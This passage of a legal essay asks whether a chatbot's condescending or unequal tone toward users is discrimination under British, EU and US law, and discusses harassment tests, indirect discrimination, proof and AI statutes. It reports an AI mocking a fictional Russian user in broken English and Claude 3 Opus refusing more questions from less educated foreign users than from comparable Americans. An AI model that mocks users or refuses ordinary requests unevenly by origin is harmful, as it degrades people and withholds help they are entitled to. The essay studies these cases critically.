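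The House of Lords disagreed in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). Its test was whether Mr. James would have received the same treatment but for his sex. According to XpertHR's *Lords approve "but for" test in direct discrimination cases*, intention, motive, reason and purpose are irrelevant after this ruling.

Judges don't need to ask why someone acted when a criterion is tied to sex by definition, as pension age was. For other criteria they do ask, though the reason needn't be conscious. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), the House of Lords held that an employer can discriminate without realizing it. That question is hard to apply to a chatbot, which may have no mind to examine. A court could rely instead on what caused the reply, which a paired comparison can identify, but no judgment appears to have decided whether that is enough.

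The Equality Act 2010 now defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. If the second algebra student got the easier explanation because of her name, the developer couldn't defend itself by saying it meant the chatbot to be kind. She would still have to persuade a court that a correct, friendly explanation was less favorable than a short one.

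### Harassment by purpose or effect

Section 26 of the same Act covers harassment, which a claimant can prove without a comparison with anyone else. Harassment is unwanted conduct related to a protected characteristic that has either the purpose or the effect of violating someone's dignity, or of creating an "intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment" for them.

When a claim rests on effect, the tribunal must consider how the person perceived the conduct, the other circumstances, and whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect. In *Pemberton v Inwood* (2018), the Court of Appeal explained that the claim fails if the person didn't feel that her dignity had been violated, or if it wasn't reasonable to see the conduct that way. A very sensitive user therefore can't win on her feelings alone, and a user who wasn't bothered by the reply can't win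 either.

Intent can still matter as one of the circumstances a tribunal considers. In *Richmond Pharmacology v Dhaliwal* (2009), a manager told a departing employee of Indian descent that they would probably meet again unless she was "married off in India". The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a finding of harassment under an earlier version of the law, but warned that trivial or passing remarks don't always violate dignity, especially if any offense was clearly unintended.

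The mystery number in a box would almost certainly fail this test. Claude's reply in broken English to Alexei, the invented Russian villager, is more likely to meet it. The reply mocks his national origin, which the Act treats as part of race, and a real user in his position could reasonably feel degraded. Claims about services go to the civil courts instead of employment tribunals, but the definition of harassment is the same. However, the harassment rule for services doesn't cover religion or sexual orientation, so a user mocked for either would have to claim direct discrimination.

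The European Union's Race Equality Directive, adopted in 2000, also uses the phrase "purpose or effect" and covers education and services. To count as harassment under the directive, conduct must both violate a person's dignity and create a hostile or degrading environment, whereas the British Act requires only one of these. A single insulting reply might violate someone's dignity without creating such an environment, although the directive lets member states define harassment in line with their own laws.

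### Whether tone is part of a service

Under section 31 of the Equality Act, failing to provide a service includes failing to provide it in the manner, or at the quality, that the provider usually offers the public. A company that normally explained algebra respectfully but talked down to one group would be departing from its usual manner.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar view in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company mounted its meters at a height of six or seven meters in a mostly Roma district, but at eye level elsewhere. Everyone got electricity, but the Court described the practice as offensive and stigmatizing, and held that it could be discrimination.

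Very small differences may not count as unlawful discrimination. In *Automotive Products v Peake* (1977), a factory let women leave five minutes before men to avoid the rush at the gates. The Court of Appeal found no unlawful discrimination, partly because Lord Denning thought the law shouldn't do away with chivalry. He later withdrew that reason and relied only on the difference being trivial. Someone could use either argument to defend a language model's slightly warmer tone toward women, but only the triviality argument would have much chance today.

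American law offers less protection to someone using a chatbot at home. A federal statute from 1866 protects the right to make contracts regardless of race, but in *Arguello v. Conoco* (2003) a federal appeals court rejected the claim of a customer whom a gas station clerk had racially insulted, because she had completed her purchase. Under that reasoning, a patronizing explanation from a chatbot would not support a claim either. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act is broader and requires businesses to provide "full and equal" services, but plaintiffs must generally show intentional discrimination.

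A developer probably couldn't avoid liability under any of these laws by blaming the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That case was about wrong information on fares, but the reasoning would apply equally to an insult.

### A name compared with a writing style

One chatbot might give a student an easier explanation because her name is Ashley, and another might do so because she hedges. She may not notice any difference, but a lawyer would treat the two cases separately.

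| Claim | Reply triggered by a name | Reply triggered by a writing style |
|---|---|---|
| Title VI, against an American school | Covers race but not sex; unclear whether an unplanned reaction to a name is intentional | Unequal effect alone is no longer enough for the Education Department |
| Direct discrimination in Britain | Plausible if the name served as a sign of sex or race | Difficult, unless the model took the style as a sign of sex or race |
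| Indirect discrimination in Britain | Rarely needed | Plausible, but the company can try to justify the practice |

Indirect discrimination is the British counterpart of disparate impact. A practice that applies to everyone is unlawful if it puts a group at a particular disadvantage and isn't a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Matching an explanation to the wording of a question is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be over whether the company could do it with less disadvantage to women. A company can't use this defense for direct discrimination unless the discrimination is based on age.

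Claimants don't have to explain why a practice disadvantages their group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), non-White civil servants over 35 passed a promotion test much less often than others, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the disadvantage was enough. This rule would help claimants in cases about language models, since even the developers often can't explain a disparity.

Which column a case belongs in depends on what happens inside the model. A dialect works as a signal of race, as a name can, if it leads the model to infer that the user is Black and that inference changes the reply, but not if the model is only mirroring informal writing. Researchers can only partly distinguish these two processes, so a claim could depend on evidence that nobody can yet produce. In Britain, a developer has no defense if the model guesses wrong, because direct discrimination there includes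 treating someone badly for a characteristic they only appear to have.

### Proving the comparison

A user sees only her own reply, but she can check for a difference by sending the same question many times under different names. In Britain and the EU, once she presents facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the company must prove that it did not discriminate. This helps her a good deal because the company holds the records and may have since replaced the model she used.

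Proof of an average difference doesn't show that it affected a particular woman. Suppose a model gives a patronizing explanation with probability *p* when the user has a woman's name and *q* when the user has a man's name, and a woman's name never makes one less likely. Among women who get such an explanation, the share who got it because of their names is (*p* − *q*)/*p*. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, and this share exceeds one half only if *p* is more than twice *q*. With rates of 52% and 48%, the share is 4/52, or about 8%.

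A large disparity easily passes the test. In the biography experiment, Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.01% from less educated Americans. The less educated Americans are the right comparison because education isn't a protected characteristic. If the biographies had differed only in origin, foreign origin would account for about 72% of the foreign users' refusals by the same formula. A claimant with weaker numbers could argue that a higher risk of being patronized is itself less favorable treatment, but she would be asking a court to accept a new argument.

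### AI statutes and tone

No published judgment, regulator's guidance or AI statute from 2025 or 2026 appears to treat a chatbot's tone toward its user as discrimination. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 looked like the US law most likely to do so, because it would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in high-risk systems. The state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops that duty.

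The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from January 1, 2027. When it passed, a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could still have delayed that date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law regulates automated systems that materially influence "consequential decisions", such as who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. Companies must tell people when they use such a system. They must also give people who get a bad result a way to correct their data and, where commercially reasonable, a human review.

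The statute doesn't cover the algebra tutor, because it excludes "classroom personalization" and routine student support from consequential decisions. It also excludes chatbots that answer questions in ordinary language, if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. Communicating a decision is excluded too, so a condescending rejection letter wouldn't count as a consequential decision. If the tutor's assessments helped decide which students entered an advanced class, the law could apply to that decision, but not to how the tutor explained things. Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, and Colorado's older anti-discrimination law remains in force alongside it.

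The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies some educational systems as high-risk, including those that evaluate what students have learned. Developers of these systems must check their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act sets no standard for tone, so whether a difference in tone is unlawful depends on discrimination law.

### What legal definitions can settle

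*Griggs* and *James* count against the claim that an unintended difference can't, by definition, be discrimination. For decades, judges in both countries have used a concept of discrimination that doesn't require a hostile motive.

The law doesn't settle whether an unintended difference wrongs anyone, because lawmakers and judges also have to consider who may sue, what claimants can prove and what compliance costs. In *Sandoval*, the Supreme Court decided whether Congress had let individuals sue, not whether an English-only driving test was fair. A tutor that explains algebra badly to speakers of one dialect harms them as much after the Education Department's rule change as before it. A difference too small for a court to act on may also be worth correcting if the correction is easy.

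The harassment test is the most useful part of the law for moral purposes because it takes users' reactions seriously without letting the most easily offended user set the standard. It depends on both whether someone felt degraded and whether that reaction was reasonable in the circumstances, which can include how often people have talked down to that person's group. But the test doesn't help a student who enjoys the easier explanation and never learns that her name prompted it, so any claim that she was wronged has to rest on moral argument.
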